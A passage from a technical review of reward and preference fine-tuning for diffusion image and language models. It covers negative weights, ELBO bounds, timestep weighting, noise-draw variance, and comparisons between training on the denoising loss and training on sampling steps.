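α·(v_good − v_old) = (1 − α)·(v_old − v_bad)

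so moving toward the good images and moving away from the bad ones are the same direction. With unlimited data and a perfect model, the bad images would add nothing except a larger step.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, repeated the experiment and found that training on the v⁻ term alone collapses too. They trace both collapses to an assumption in the theory, that v_old is the average velocity target of the images it generates. In practice the two differ by some gap e. Write g for the direction that improves the reward and q for the average value of r at a noised input. The updates are then proportional to

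- g + q·e for the v⁺ term
- g − (1 − q)·e for the v⁻ term
- 2g + (2q − 1)·e for both together

At q = 0.6, the v⁺ term contains 0.6·e and the v⁻ term contains −0.4·e, leaving 0.2·e in their sum. On this account, bad images helped largely by cancelling an error that arises when a model trains on its own outputs. The speed of the collapse fits this explanation better than a gradual loss of variety from repeated reweighting. Guidance creates a separate mismatch, as in McAllister and colleagues' runs without a reward, because the images no longer come from the unguided prediction. *GuidanceNFT* (2026) links this mismatch to collapse in DiffusionNFT and corrects it by learning a new centre for the loss from the guided samples.

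The cancellation is only partial, so DiffusionNFT also needs its old model to lag behind the current one. If the code copies the current model into v_old after every update, v = v_old at the start of the next update, so the pull has no gradient and training collapses even with both terms. Wan and colleagues tested whether the lag helps because it creates the pull or because the images come from a slower-changing model. Training still collapsed when they kept those images but removed the pull. They also tried dropping the lag and taking two updates per batch, so that the pull acted on the second. That run stayed stable for as long as they observed it, but learned about 15 times more slowly.

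The ablation is therefore weak evidence that bad images contain information the good ones lack. Collapse is also not inevitable with positive weights, since Fan and colleagues prevented it by adding a training term that kept the model close to the original.

Negative weights have a more modest statistical benefit, which Xue and colleagues also point out. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. Suppose half of the images are good. If there is no gap, weights of 1 and 0 produce the same average update as weights of +½ and −½. But the average squared weight is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second, so the second update has roughly half the variance.

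### Pushing down a lower bound

Methods that use the loss in place of log-probability have another problem with negative weights, even when the loss stays finite. Training can lower a bad output's ELBO by widening the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability, without making the output less likely. For example, if an output's log-probability is −10 and its ELBO is −12, training can push the ELBO down to −15 while the log-probability stays at −10.

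*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) addresses negative weights in diffusion language models that generate text by filling in hidden words. Its method, Sandwiched Policy Gradient, raises the ELBO of answers with positive advantages and lowers an upper bound on the log-probability of answers with negative advantages. The sum of these bounds, weighted by the advantages, is therefore a lower bound on the objective that exact log-probabilities would give.

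The ELBO and the upper bound both average over many partly hidden versions of the answer, and differ mainly in when they take the logarithm. For each hidden word, the ELBO averages the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct word. The upper bound raises that probability to a power of at least 1, averages the results, and then takes the logarithm. The table shows the difference for one word in two partly hidden versions, using a power of 1 and ignoring weights and constants.

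| Probability of the word in the two versions | Average of the logarithms (ELBO) | Logarithm of the average (upper bound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.01 | −2.36 | −0.79 |
| 0.9 and 0.0001 | −4.66 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.01 | −2.65 | −1.37 |

Making an improbable guess less probable lowers the ELBO a lot but barely changes the upper bound. To lower the upper bound, training has to reduce the probability of the confident prediction that makes the model likely to write the bad answer.

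The guarantee is limited because the upper bound can lie far above the true log-probability. The full bound includes a constant that doesn't depend on the network but grows without limit as the number of denoising steps increases. Estimating the bound from a few partly hidden versions also biases the estimate downward, because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues get their best results by giving the upper bound and the ELBO equal weight for bad answers, which also makes the gradient less noisy.

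They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model, on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH500) and two kinds of puzzle. In one of the puzzles, Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three answer lengths.

| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
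| Before training | 75.5 | 31.7 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO lowered | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound lowered | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture lowered | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from using the bad answers at all. On Countdown, lowering their ELBO added 21.6 points, and switching to the mixture added another 2.8. The smaller differences are uncertain because the researchers used test accuracy to choose both the reported checkpoint and the upper bound's power, while the ELBO has no power to tune. How the code hides words can matter more than the choice of bound. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues hide words in blocks, which matches how the model writes. With random hiding, the upper-bound version scored only 45.4 on Countdown.

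With 256-token answers, the mixture solved 94.0% of the Sudoku puzzles, compared with 67.0% for the best earlier method tested. On Countdown, the figures were 70.7% and 52.3%.

### When negative examples can do harm

The language-model results are better evidence than the DiffusionNFT ablation that negative examples help, because training on good answers alone was stable in the language-model experiments and still did worse. A program can also check the answers to these tasks, so an answer marked wrong usually is wrong.

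Image rewards are less reliable, and negative weights make their errors more harmful. Suppose a model generates 24 images for a prompt, and the scorer gives 23 of them a reward of 1 and the last a reward of 0. Subtracting the mean leaves weights of about +0.04 on each accepted image and −0.96 on the rejected one, so the rejected image counts 23 times as much as any other. If the scorer was wrong, the update strongly trains the model away from a correct image. This is a realistic risk with GenEval, since the *EPIC* audit judged most of the rejected images it checked to be correct. Training against rejected outputs can also do harm when the labels are right, as it did in Diffusion-DPO training on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Using the raw rewards as weights would give the rejected image in this example a weight of 0, leaving it out of the update.

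## How should the loss be weighted across noise levels?

The timestep weighting w(t) determines how much each noise level counts in training, just as advantages determine how much each output counts. Developers often don't choose this weighting, because it depends on whether their code measures the error in the noise, the velocity or the clean output. In reward training on images, the weighting that matches log-probability has done badly, and weightings that emphasise high noise have done better.

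### A prediction target is also a weighting

Write u = ε − x₀ for the true velocity. Since xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε, the clean output is xₜ − t·u and the noise is xₜ + (1 − t)·u. Replacing u with the network's prediction v gives its estimates x̂ and ε̂, whose errors are

x̂ − x₀ = −t·(v − u)

ε̂ − ε = (1 − t)·(v − u)

Squaring these gives a clean-output loss of t² times the velocity loss and a noise loss of (1 − t)² times the velocity loss. At t = 0.9, the same mistake counts 81 times as much in the clean-output loss as in the noise loss. *Timestep Weighting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses these conversions to compare methods that looked unrelated. The conversions are exact only when a single velocity network supplies all three predictions.

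The ELBO's equal weight for every unit of log-SNR amounts to a weight of 1/(t·(1 − t)) on the noise loss. Converting to the velocity loss multiplies this by (1 − t)²:

(1 − t)² / (t·(1 − t)) = (1 − t)/t

This weighting strongly favours low noise. Between t = 0.01 and t = 1, 61% of the total weight falls below t = 0.1 and only 5% above t = 0.5. Without a cutoff near zero, the total would be infinite.

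DiffusionNFT uses a self-normalised loss. Zheng and colleagues divide the clean-output loss by the average absolute error of the same prediction, and treat the divisor as a constant when they compute gradients. One factor of t cancels, leaving

t·‖v − u‖² / mean|v − u|

Choi and colleagues use the same formula, which has a basic weight of t and also adjusts to each noise draw. Doubling every error doesn't change the size of the gradient at the network's output, so one badly predicted draw can't dominate an update.

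| Loss | Weight on the velocity loss | Share of weight above t = 0.5 | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELBO | (1 − t)/t | 5%, starting from t = 0.01 | two of the estimators that Choi and colleagues tested |
| Noise | (1 − t)² | 12.5% | FPO |
| Velocity, reduced at high noise | 1 − t | 25% | a DiffusionNFT ablation |
| Velocity | 1 | 50% | Advantage Weighted Matching, FPO++ |
| Self-normalised clean output | t / mean\|v − u\| | 75%, ignoring the divisor | DiffusionNFT and the main experiments of Choi and colleagues |
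| Clean output | t² | 87.5% | V-GRPO, another method for image models |

A method's derivation and its code can use different weightings. McAllister and colleagues derive FPO's probability ratio from the ELBO, which weights the noise loss by 1/(t·(1 − t)). Ma, Shi and colleagues describe a version of FPO that uses the noise loss without this factor.

### Shape and scale

Multiplying a weighting by a constant leaves its shape unchanged but can still affect training. In FPO, the constant multiplies the loss difference inside the exponential, so a larger constant makes the ratio reach its clipping limit sooner. In Diffusion-DPO, a larger constant has the same effect as a larger β. In Advantage Weighted Matching, it strengthens the reward term relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The constant acts purely as a step size only in a plain weighted loss, where the Adam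 optimiser largely cancels its effect.

Changing the prediction target usually changes both the shape and the scale of the weighting. The average of t² over all noise levels is one third, so switching from the velocity loss to the clean-output loss cuts the average weight by two thirds. To separate the two effects, Ma, Shi and colleagues computed each weighted loss on the same 512 examples with the starting model, then rescaled the losses to the same root-mean-square value. The losses therefore start at the same scale, but their scales can diverge during training.

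Kang and colleagues accounted for both effects when they gave high noise more influence in preference training. Their w(t) equals 1 plus a term that grows with the ratio of noise to signal. They avoid small weights at low noise because w(t) multiplies β, so a small value would also weaken the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model and could ruin the images. Adding this weight to their other changes raised the average win rate against the starting model from 76.95% to 78.83%.

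Developers can also weight the loss by sampling some noise levels more often, which has the same average effect on an ordinary loss as multiplying by explicit weights. The two are not equivalent for methods such as FPO, which apply an exponential and a clip to the sampled loss.

### Two ablations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Choi and colleagues tested three weightings on GenEval: the ELBO's, a constant weight on the velocity loss, and the self-normalised one. For each, they estimated the probability ratio either from a single noise level or from all the levels together. Four of the six combinations trained stably and reached high scores. The two that used the ELBO's weighting failed.

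Choi and colleagues' main finding is that "ELBO-based" estimators beat probabilities computed from sampling steps. They use that term for all six estimators, so the finding does not by itself support the ELBO's own weighting. They don't explain the two failures. The random choice of noise level can't be the whole explanation, because the version that used every level failed too.

The scale of the ELBO's weights may have contributed to the failures. All six runs used the same β and penalty strength. If the ten noise levels were evenly spaced, as the paper's algorithm specifies, the ELBO's weights would average 1.93, compared with 1 for the constant weighting, and the level at t = 0.1 would receive 47% of the total weight. A smaller scale might have prevented the failures, but the experiment did not test this.

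Zheng and colleagues compared weights of 1 − t, 1 and t with the self-normalised loss in DiffusionNFT. Training collapsed with 1 − t and was more stable with more weight at high noise. The self-normalised loss matched or beat the fixed weightings. Training collapsed with 1 − t even though it favours low noise much less than the ELBO does. The 1 − t weight is 9 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, while the ELBO weight is 81 times as large. DiffusionNFT doesn't use log-probability, so a poor estimate of it can't have caused the collapse.

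Knowing whether a weighted loss is still a bound doesn't help in choosing a weighting either. Training collapsed with the weighting 1 − t, even though it meets Kingma and Gao's condition for a bound on the log-probability of noisy copies. FPO trains robots successfully with (1 − t)², which doesn't meet the condition.

### The best weighting depends on the reward

The most detailed evidence comes from Ma, Shi and colleagues, who used a version of FPO to fine-tune a small model that generates CIFAR-10 images without prompts. They multiplied the velocity loss by tᵖ and tested different values of p. (The formulas here are converted from their paper, which puts t = 0 at pure noise and uses a different exponent.) Setting p = 0 gives the velocity loss, p = 2 gives the clean-output loss, and higher values weight high noise still more heavily.

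There were 630 runs, one for each combination of six rewards, seven shapes, five scales and three random seeds. Each run's score was the highest reward it reached on a fixed validation set. The table gives the best shape at the reference scale.

| Reward | What it measures | Best weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-A35 | a car, with red concentrated in one patch of the image | t⁴ |
| Mixed | a car, with fine red texture in the same patch | t⁴ |
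| CLIP | how confidently CLIP classifies the image as a car | t⁴ |
| SimCLR | similarity to cars according to another frozen network | t⁴ |
| Digit7 | a handwritten 7 with a suitable size and position | t³ |
| Edge | edge statistics that match those of real CIFAR-10 images | t² |

The velocity loss was not the best choice for any reward, and neither was 1/t or 1/t², the two shapes that gave more weight to low noise. The grid stopped at t⁴, so a more extreme weighting might have worked better for the four rewards where t⁴ was best. In a separate comparison, t⁸ was the best fixed weighting for CLIP and Mixed.

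The results broadly fit the idea that rewards for an image's overall content need high noise, where the model determines layout, and rewards for detail need lower noise. Mixed fits less well, because it rewards fine texture but still worked best with the high-noise weightings t⁴ or t⁸. It also requires a recognisable car, which the model may have to learn to produce before texture adds much to the reward.

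Changing the scale by a factor of up to two in either direction never changed the best shape for Auto-A35, CLIP, SimCLR or Edge, but it did for Mixed and Digit7. For Mixed, keeping the original shape at another scale lowered the reward by up to 0.127, which is large for a score between 0 and 1. Choosing the shape before the scale is therefore reasonable, but the shape may need to be checked again afterwards.

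These experiments also bear on the instability McAllister and colleagues encountered when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ma, Shi and colleagues found that replacing the velocity weighting with the clean-output weighting, t², substantially reduced this kind of instability on CIFAR-10 for several rewards. For Digit7, the peak reward rose from 0.31 to 0.65. However, some SimCLR and Auto-A35 runs with t² still deteriorated late in training, and CLIP reached only 0.39 with t², compared with 0.86 with t⁸.

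The best weighting also varied in a smaller text-to-image test with V-GRPO. t² worked best for GenEval, t⁴ worked best for text rendering by the end of training, and PickScore reached nearly the same peak with a constant weight and with t³. Each setting had only one training run, so these rankings could easily change.

### Robots trained from scratch

Emphasizing high noise did not help as consistently in the robot experiments. Ma, Shi and colleagues trained simulated robots from scratch with FPO and FPO++. Multiplying FPO's usual weighting, (1 − t)², by t moves the emphasis toward the middle noise levels. This change raised the average peak return from 164 to 193 on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, and from 713 to 760 on a walking task.

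FPO++ starts from the velocity loss. More emphasis on high noise helped on its Cartpole task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, but not on Spot, a four-legged robot. Spot's peak return was 314 with the velocity loss and 233 with a weight of t. Two other walking robots, G1 and Go2, also did best with the velocity loss.

McAllister and colleagues found that FPO did better with the noise loss than with the velocity loss on simulated control tasks, so favouring low noise isn't always harmful. One possible reason is that a robot's action is a short list of numbers whose exact values affect the result, while most of an image latent's fine detail has little effect on a score such as GenEval. No experiment has tested this explanation.

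### Changing the weighting during training

Ma, Shi and colleagues also tried schedules that start by strongly emphasizing high noise and gradually shift toward lower noise. The shift took place between updates 160 and 260 of 800 for CLIP and Mixed, and between updates 200 and 400 for Digit7. The table compares each schedule with the best fixed weighting, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Best fixed weighting | Peak reward | Schedule | Peak reward |
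| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | t⁸ | 0.865 | t⁸ to t² | 0.911 |
| Mixed | t⁸ | 0.908 | t⁸ to t³ | 0.987 |
| Digit7 | t² | 0.654 | t⁶ to 1 | 0.690 |

The Digit7 result is the clearest evidence that timing matters. A constant weight reached only 0.31 when used from the start, yet it worked well for the later updates. A milder schedule, from t⁶ to t², reached 0.642, slightly less than t² alone. With CLIP, runs with fixed weightings collapsed and stopped early, but the schedule prevented this, and its final reward of 0.907 was close to its peak.

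The researchers designed these schedules after seeing earlier learning curves, so the gains may be smaller on a new reward. A better fixed weighting can achieve much of the gain. To find one, they measured before training how consistently the rewarded images pushed the network's prediction in the same direction at each noise level, then gave the more consistent levels more weight. This fixed weighting reached 0.899 on CLIP, and the schedule beat it in only two of three paired runs. All 33 runs that recalculated the weights from scratch every 20 updates deteriorated.

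For the robots, the schedules instead shifted the emphasis toward higher noise. They averaged 208 on Acrobot and 780 on the walking task, compared with 193 and 760 for the best fixed weightings. But separate batches of runs with those fixed weightings averaged 214 and 816, so it is uncertain whether the schedules are better.

A developer can also choose a weighting by elimination. Ma, Shi and colleagues started four image-model training runs with different weightings, dropped two after 200 updates and another after 400, and finished the last one. This took half the computation of four full runs, and the selected weightings beat both the velocity and clean-output weightings on all four rewards tested. However, in a replay of recorded robot runs, dropping candidates after 20% of training eliminated the best weighting for the Spot robot, and the return was 233 instead of 314.

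### Why the likelihood weighting can train badly

A perfect network with unlimited data would make the same predictions under any positive weighting, so a bad weighting can worsen predictions only because of limited data, limited capacity or the path that training takes.

A formula that Ma, Shi and colleagues derive shows where the reward has most to teach. If training moves the model from the reference distribution to the optimum π\*, the ideal prediction changes by

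v\* − v_ref = −(t/(1 − t))·∇ log E[exp(R/β) | xₜ]

where the average runs over the clean outputs that could have produced xₜ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to xₜ. For a smooth reward, the factor t makes this change vanish as the noise does. A lightly noised image already shows nearly everything about the clean one, so the reward hardly affects how the network should denoise it.

Suppose the outputs are single numbers, the reference model produces N(0, 1), and the reward favours N(1, 1). The velocity prediction must then change by t/(t² + (1 − t)²), which is 0.12 at t = 0.1 (low noise) and 1.10 at t = 0.9 (high noise). Individual training targets scatter around the ideal prediction with a standard deviation of 1.10 at both levels, so the required change is about as large as the scatter at high noise but only about a ninth of it at low noise. If only the model's mean is trained, the ELBO's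 weighting makes the two levels contribute equally to the average gradient, but the random variation in that gradient is nine times as large at t = 0.1.

In this example, the ELBO measures the change in log-probability correctly, but its gradient is noisier than necessary. The same problem may have ruined the runs with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but this is conjecture because neither Choi and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues measured gradient noise at each noise level. Alternatively, short sampling runs may leave small flaws in the generated images, which a weighting focused on low noise then trains the network to reproduce.

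Ma, Shi and colleagues propose a broader explanation, which they call the behavioural-gap hypothesis. They suggest that the best weighting depends on how far the model's current behaviour is from high-reward behaviour, so it changes as training closes the gap. They looked for evidence by comparing gradients from different noise levels, computed on separate batches. In robots learning from scratch, these gradients often pointed in similar directions early in training but were less aligned later. In fine-tuned image models, they were usually only weakly aligned.

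However, agreement between gradients did not reliably indicate good training. It increased as the Auto-A35 and SimCLR runs with t² weighting got worse, but decreased as a CLIP run with the same weighting got worse. The measurements fit the hypothesis only loosely, and developers still have to try several weightings to find the best one for a new reward.

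## How many noise draws does a loss-based score need?

With any timestep weighting, a loss-based score is an average over all noise levels and noise samples. Training code can't compute this average exactly, so it uses an estimate from a few noised copies of the output, often just one. One copy can be enough when training covers many thousands of outputs, because most of the errors cancel, but ranking one output against another takes many more copies.

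### Two sources of variance

The estimate varies for two reasons. The random noise levels may happen to be high or low, and at each level the random noise may happen to be easy or hard to predict. Suppose the code picks n noise levels and makes k noised copies at each. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, show that the variance of the estimate is

A/n + B/(n·k)

A measures how much the average loss differs between noise levels, and B measures how much the loss differs between copies at the same level. Each copy needs one run of the network, so the score takes n·k runs. For a fixed number of runs, the second term is the same however the copies are divided among noise levels, and the first is smallest when every copy has its own level. If A = 3 and B = 1, four copies at one level give a variance of 3.25, while one copy at each of four levels gives 1.

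*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) measured both parts of the variance in a language model and found that most of it came from the choice of noise level. It recommends fixed levels instead of random ones. This removes that part of the variance but leaves a constant error, which is small if the average loss changes smoothly between the fixed levels.

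### Noise can also cause bias

The estimated loss is correct on average, but many methods then put it through a logistic or exponential function, and the result is wrong on average. Suppose the true scaled margin of a preference pair is 2, and noise makes the estimate either 0 or 4 with equal probability. The logistic function of the true margin is about 0.88, but the average of its values at the two estimates is about 0.74.

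| Quantity | At the true value, 2 | At 0 | At 4 | Average of the two estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference loss, −log σ | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Weight of the update, 1 − σ | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Probability ratio, if 2 were a log-ratio | 7.4 | 1.0 | 54.6 | 27.8 |

The pair gets more than twice the influence it should have, and the probability ratio is almost four times its true value. Longer training doesn't correct this, because every update has the same bias. Averaging more draws reduces the bias by reducing the variance. If the noise in a log-ratio from one draw is normally distributed with a variance of 1, the average ratio is 1.65 times its true value with one draw and 1.06 times with eight.

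Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias in the preference loss never exceeds the standard deviation of the scaled margin. This bound can be very loose, since in the example the standard deviation is 2 and the bias is 0.23. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) derives similar bounds for a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

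### How diffusion language models hide and restore words

Most research on this problem concerns diffusion language models. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes unstable training to noisy ELBO estimates.

These models learn to fill in blanks. The training code blanks out each token of an answer (a word or part of a word) with probability t and leaves the prompt visible. To write an answer, the model starts with only blanks and fills in some of them at each step. The training loss gives a lower bound on the answer's log-probability:

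ELBO = E[ (1/t) · sum of log p(token | visible text) over the hidden tokens ]

Dividing by t makes up for the tokens that stayed visible. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the model always gives the correct token a log-probability of −1, so the ELBO is −100. At t = 0.1, about ten tokens are hidden. Their log-probabilities sum to about −10, and dividing by t gives about −100. However, the number of hidden tokens has a standard deviation of 3, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 30. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the exact number of tokens to hide and dividing by the exact fraction hidden, which gives −100 every time in this example.

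### What LLaDA 1.5 changed

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on 350,000 preference pairs, using the DPO loss with ELBOs in place of log-probabilities, as Diffusion-DPO does for images. The DPO margin combines four ELBO estimates, each averaged over eight partly masked copies of a response, and each copy has its own noise level.

The policy and the reference model receive the same noised copies of each output. A copy that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the error cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. In the Gaussian example used for Diffusion-DPO, where the margin is 0.5, the estimated margin has a standard deviation of 0.35 if the two models share noise on each output and 1.27 if all four losses use separate noise.

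The next table gives Zhu and colleagues' results for different numbers of noise draws. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and Arena-Hard compares answers to difficult user requests.

| Copies per estimate | Variance of the margin | Variance of the gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
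| 1 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4, all at one noise level | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, at two levels | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4, at four levels | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8, at eight levels | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4, at four levels, not shared | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Spreading four copies over four levels reduced the variance and improved all three scores, as the formula suggests. For a fixed pair of models, the formula also implies that using eight copies instead of one should divide the variance by 8, but the measured variance in the table fell by a factor of 44. A few extreme draws could have caused this, or the measurements may come from different stages of training.

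Using separate copies for the two models made the margin's variance about a thousand times larger, yet the GSM8K score fell by only 0.8 points and the Arena-Hard score was its highest. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate copies expose the model to more varied data. A simpler explanation is that the margin affects an update only through the factor 1 − σ, which stays between 0 and 1. The gradient's variance therefore rose only about fourfold.

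Using one copy gave about a third of the GSM8K gain from using eight. But eight copies take roughly eight times as much computation, and the table doesn't show whether using the extra computation for more preference pairs would have worked better. Some differences are also tiny, such as the HumanEval gap between four and eight copies, which is two problems out of 164.

The finished model, LLaDA 1.5, also improved from 62.2 to 66.2 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but fell from 37.0 to 35.7 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Zhu and colleagues chose the best answer length and sampling settings for each model on each main benchmark, and this choice affects the comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA 1.5 and the model it started from with identical settings at three answer lengths, and both averaged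 80.7 on GSM8K.

### One draw at 100 billion parameters

*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, December 2025) used the same kind of preference score on a model with 100 billion parameters. The model was converted from an ordinary language model into one that writes blocks of 32 tokens in order and fills in the blanks within each block by diffusion. The score adds up the log-probabilities of hidden tokens in all the blocks, and the model predicts each block with the complete text of earlier blocks as context.

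LLaDA2.0 used 1.5 million preference pairs, with β = 0.1 and one draw per estimate. One pass through this data uses 1.5 million noised copies of preferred answers, compared with 2.8 million for LLaDA 1.5, which had less than a quarter as many pairs. The larger version of LLaDA2.0 averaged 73.2 across the benchmarks, close to the 73.6 of Qwen3-30B, a conventional language model. That score reflects the whole training process, so it shows only that using one draw did not prevent a good result.

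During the earlier fine-tuning on example answers, Bie and colleagues reduced noise in two other ways. They made copies in pairs, with each token hidden in exactly one of the two, so every token contributed to the loss. They also avoided extreme noise levels, where the gradient is noisy and the model learns little. ESPO, the method He and colleagues introduce in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), also uses paired copies, but in reinforcement learning, and uses the same copies for each model it compares.

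### Using the model's own unfinished answers

He et al. argue against averaging the loss over random blanks. LLaDA generates an answer by filling in the tokens it is most confident about first, so its unfinished answers differ from randomly blanked ones. Their method, RLDF, saves the unfinished answers produced during generation and computes the loss on those.

Generating an answer typically takes about 256 steps, and computing the loss at every step would be very slow, so RLDF picks 16, favouring those where the model had the least confidence in the tokens it filled in. At each chosen step, the model predicts all the tokens of the final answer that are still missing. The code ignores any token to which the model gives a probability below 0.2, then weights the loss by the answer's advantage.

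Ignoring tokens below a probability cutoff made training much more stable. Over the first 100 updates, the average gradient size was 8 with the cutoff and 3,232 without it. The cutoff left about 13% of the answer's tokens in the loss, compared with about 2% if the model had predicted only the tokens it filled in next.

RLDF reduces noise partly by using a score that no longer estimates the ELBO. This is because the score favours uncertain steps without correcting for that choice, and leaves out the tokens that would lower the log-probability most.

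On the MATH500 mathematics problems, RLDF raised LLaDA's score from 36.4 to 43.8 with 256-token answers, compared with 38.0 for ESPO, which uses random blanks. RLDF raised the score of Dream-7B, another diffusion language model, from 38.0 to 48.6, compared with 42.4 for ESPO. ESPO did slightly better in a few other settings, such as LLaDA on HumanEval with 512-token answers. The methods differ in several ways, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from using the model's own unfinished answers.

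### Why image training often manages with one noise level

In Choi and colleagues' weighting tests, the four successful versions did about equally well whether they estimated the probability ratio from one noise level or from all levels together. The researchers recommend one level because it is simpler and takes less computation.

Each image still needs more than one run of the network, because their algorithm goes through a whole grid of noise levels for every image and adds up the losses before it updates the model. In the one-level version, each loss has its own ratio, while in the other version all the losses share a ratio averaged over the grid. The experiment therefore shows that a noisy ratio does little harm, but not that a noisy gradient would be equally harmless.

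A noisy ratio probably does little harm. The old and new policies are evaluated on the same noised image and differ by only a few updates, so their losses are almost equal and the ratio stays near 1. If the noise in the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average ratio is only 0.5% too large. With a standard deviation of 2, it would be more than seven times too large.

Images may also need fewer draws than text because each draw adds noise to the whole image, so the loss measures every part of it. When a text answer is partly hidden, the loss measures only the hidden tokens, so a draw may leave the one wrong digit in a calculation visible and not score it.

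### Training on many outputs and ranking one

In training, the noise that matters is the noise in the gradient averaged over a batch. For a batch of m outputs with n draws each, its variance has the same form as before:

C/m + D/(m·n)

C measures how much the gradient differs between outputs, and D measures how much it differs between draws for the same output. If the outputs come from an existing dataset and the number of network runs is fixed, using one draw for each of as many outputs as possible gives the lowest variance. This supports the choice made for LLaDA2.0, provided the bias from the logistic function is small.

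Reinforcement learning also has to generate its outputs, which makes it worthwhile to use each one more than once. If generating an output costs as much as g training draws, the lowest variance for a given amount of computation comes from

n = √(g·D/C)

He and colleagues report that training on 16 steps takes about as much compute as generating the answer, so g is about 16 in their setup. If C and D were equal, the best number of draws would be four. *GDSD* also gives four as an example of a small number of draws that still works for reinforcement learning on diffusion language models.

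Ranking is harder because no later updates average out a mistake. In the Gaussian model with 3,072 entries, at the noise level where signal and noise are equally strong, the loss from a single noise draw has a standard deviation of about 34, but the true losses of ordinary outputs have a standard deviation of only 20. If two ordinary outputs were compared using one draw each, the one with the lower true loss would have the lower estimated loss 67% of the time. This rises to 83% with eight draws each, the number SOLACE uses at each noise level, and to 95% with 100.

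Using the same noise for both outputs would only raise 67% to 70%, because the same noise affects each output differently. Shared noise cancels much better when the output stays the same and only the prompt or the model changes. So a diffusion classifier can compare prompts for one image with fewer draws than a reward would need to compare two images.

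## Does training on the denoising loss beat training on sampling steps?

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, methods that train on the denoising loss reach the same scores as methods that train on sampling steps, with several times less computation. Part of that reduction comes from using less computation for sampling. The evidence that training on the denoising loss also produces better models is weaker.

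### Each sampling step as an action

Training on sampling steps avoids estimating how probable a finished image is. Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats generation as a series of decisions. At each step, the policy takes in the current noisy image, the noise level and the prompt, and its action is the next, slightly cleaner image. DDPO computes the reward after the last step and applies it equally to every step.

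A sampler that adds fresh noise draws the next image from a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, so one network run gives the exact probability of the step. Flow-matching models usually sample without fresh noise, which leaves no distribution to calculate. Flow-GRPO, by Liu and colleagues, therefore adds some. A step of size h down from noise level t becomes

x_next = xₜ − h·[v + (σ²/(2t))·ε̂] + σ·√h·z

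Here ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)·v is the predicted noise, z is fresh normal noise, and σ sets the amount of randomness. The sampler removes some extra predicted noise and replaces it with new noise, which in theory leaves the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. The log-probability of the step is

−‖x_next − mean‖²/(2σ²h) + constant

The mean is everything in the first formula except the last term, so x_next differs from it only by the noise the sampler drew. Training shifts the mean of each step toward x_next if the finished image scores above average, and away from it if the image scores below average. Flow-GRPO computes and clips a separate probability ratio for each step, so it has to store the whole path.

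### What the first comparisons found

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with repeated rounds of reward-weighted regression on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In separate tests, they rewarded small JPEG files, large JPEG files, and high scores from a model that predicts aesthetic ratings. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards in all three tests. Regression did about equally well with exponential weights and with a cutoff that kept only high-scoring images. Liu and colleagues later reported that Flow-GRPO beat reward-weighted regression by a large margin, even when the regression generated fresh images during training.

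These results are weak evidence about newer loss-based methods. Reward-weighted regression never uses negative weights, whereas DDPO, in the form that Xue and colleagues analyse, subtracts a baseline from the reward, which gives poor images negative weights and pushes the model away from them. The early comparisons therefore varied both whether weights could be negative and which quantity the weights multiplied. Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), one of the newer methods, also allows negative weights but applies them to the denoising loss.

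### A noisier target

Xue and colleagues prove that DDPO is also a form of denoising training. Take two neighbouring points on a sampling path, xₜ and the slightly cleaner xₛ. Under ideal conditions, the network that makes the sampler's steps most probable is also the one that minimises

‖−ε̂/t − ∇ log p(xₜ | xₛ)‖²

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to xₜ. The ordinary denoising loss has the same form, up to a weight, with the clean output x₀ in place of xₛ. DDPO thus trains the network toward a target calculated from an image that still contains noise.

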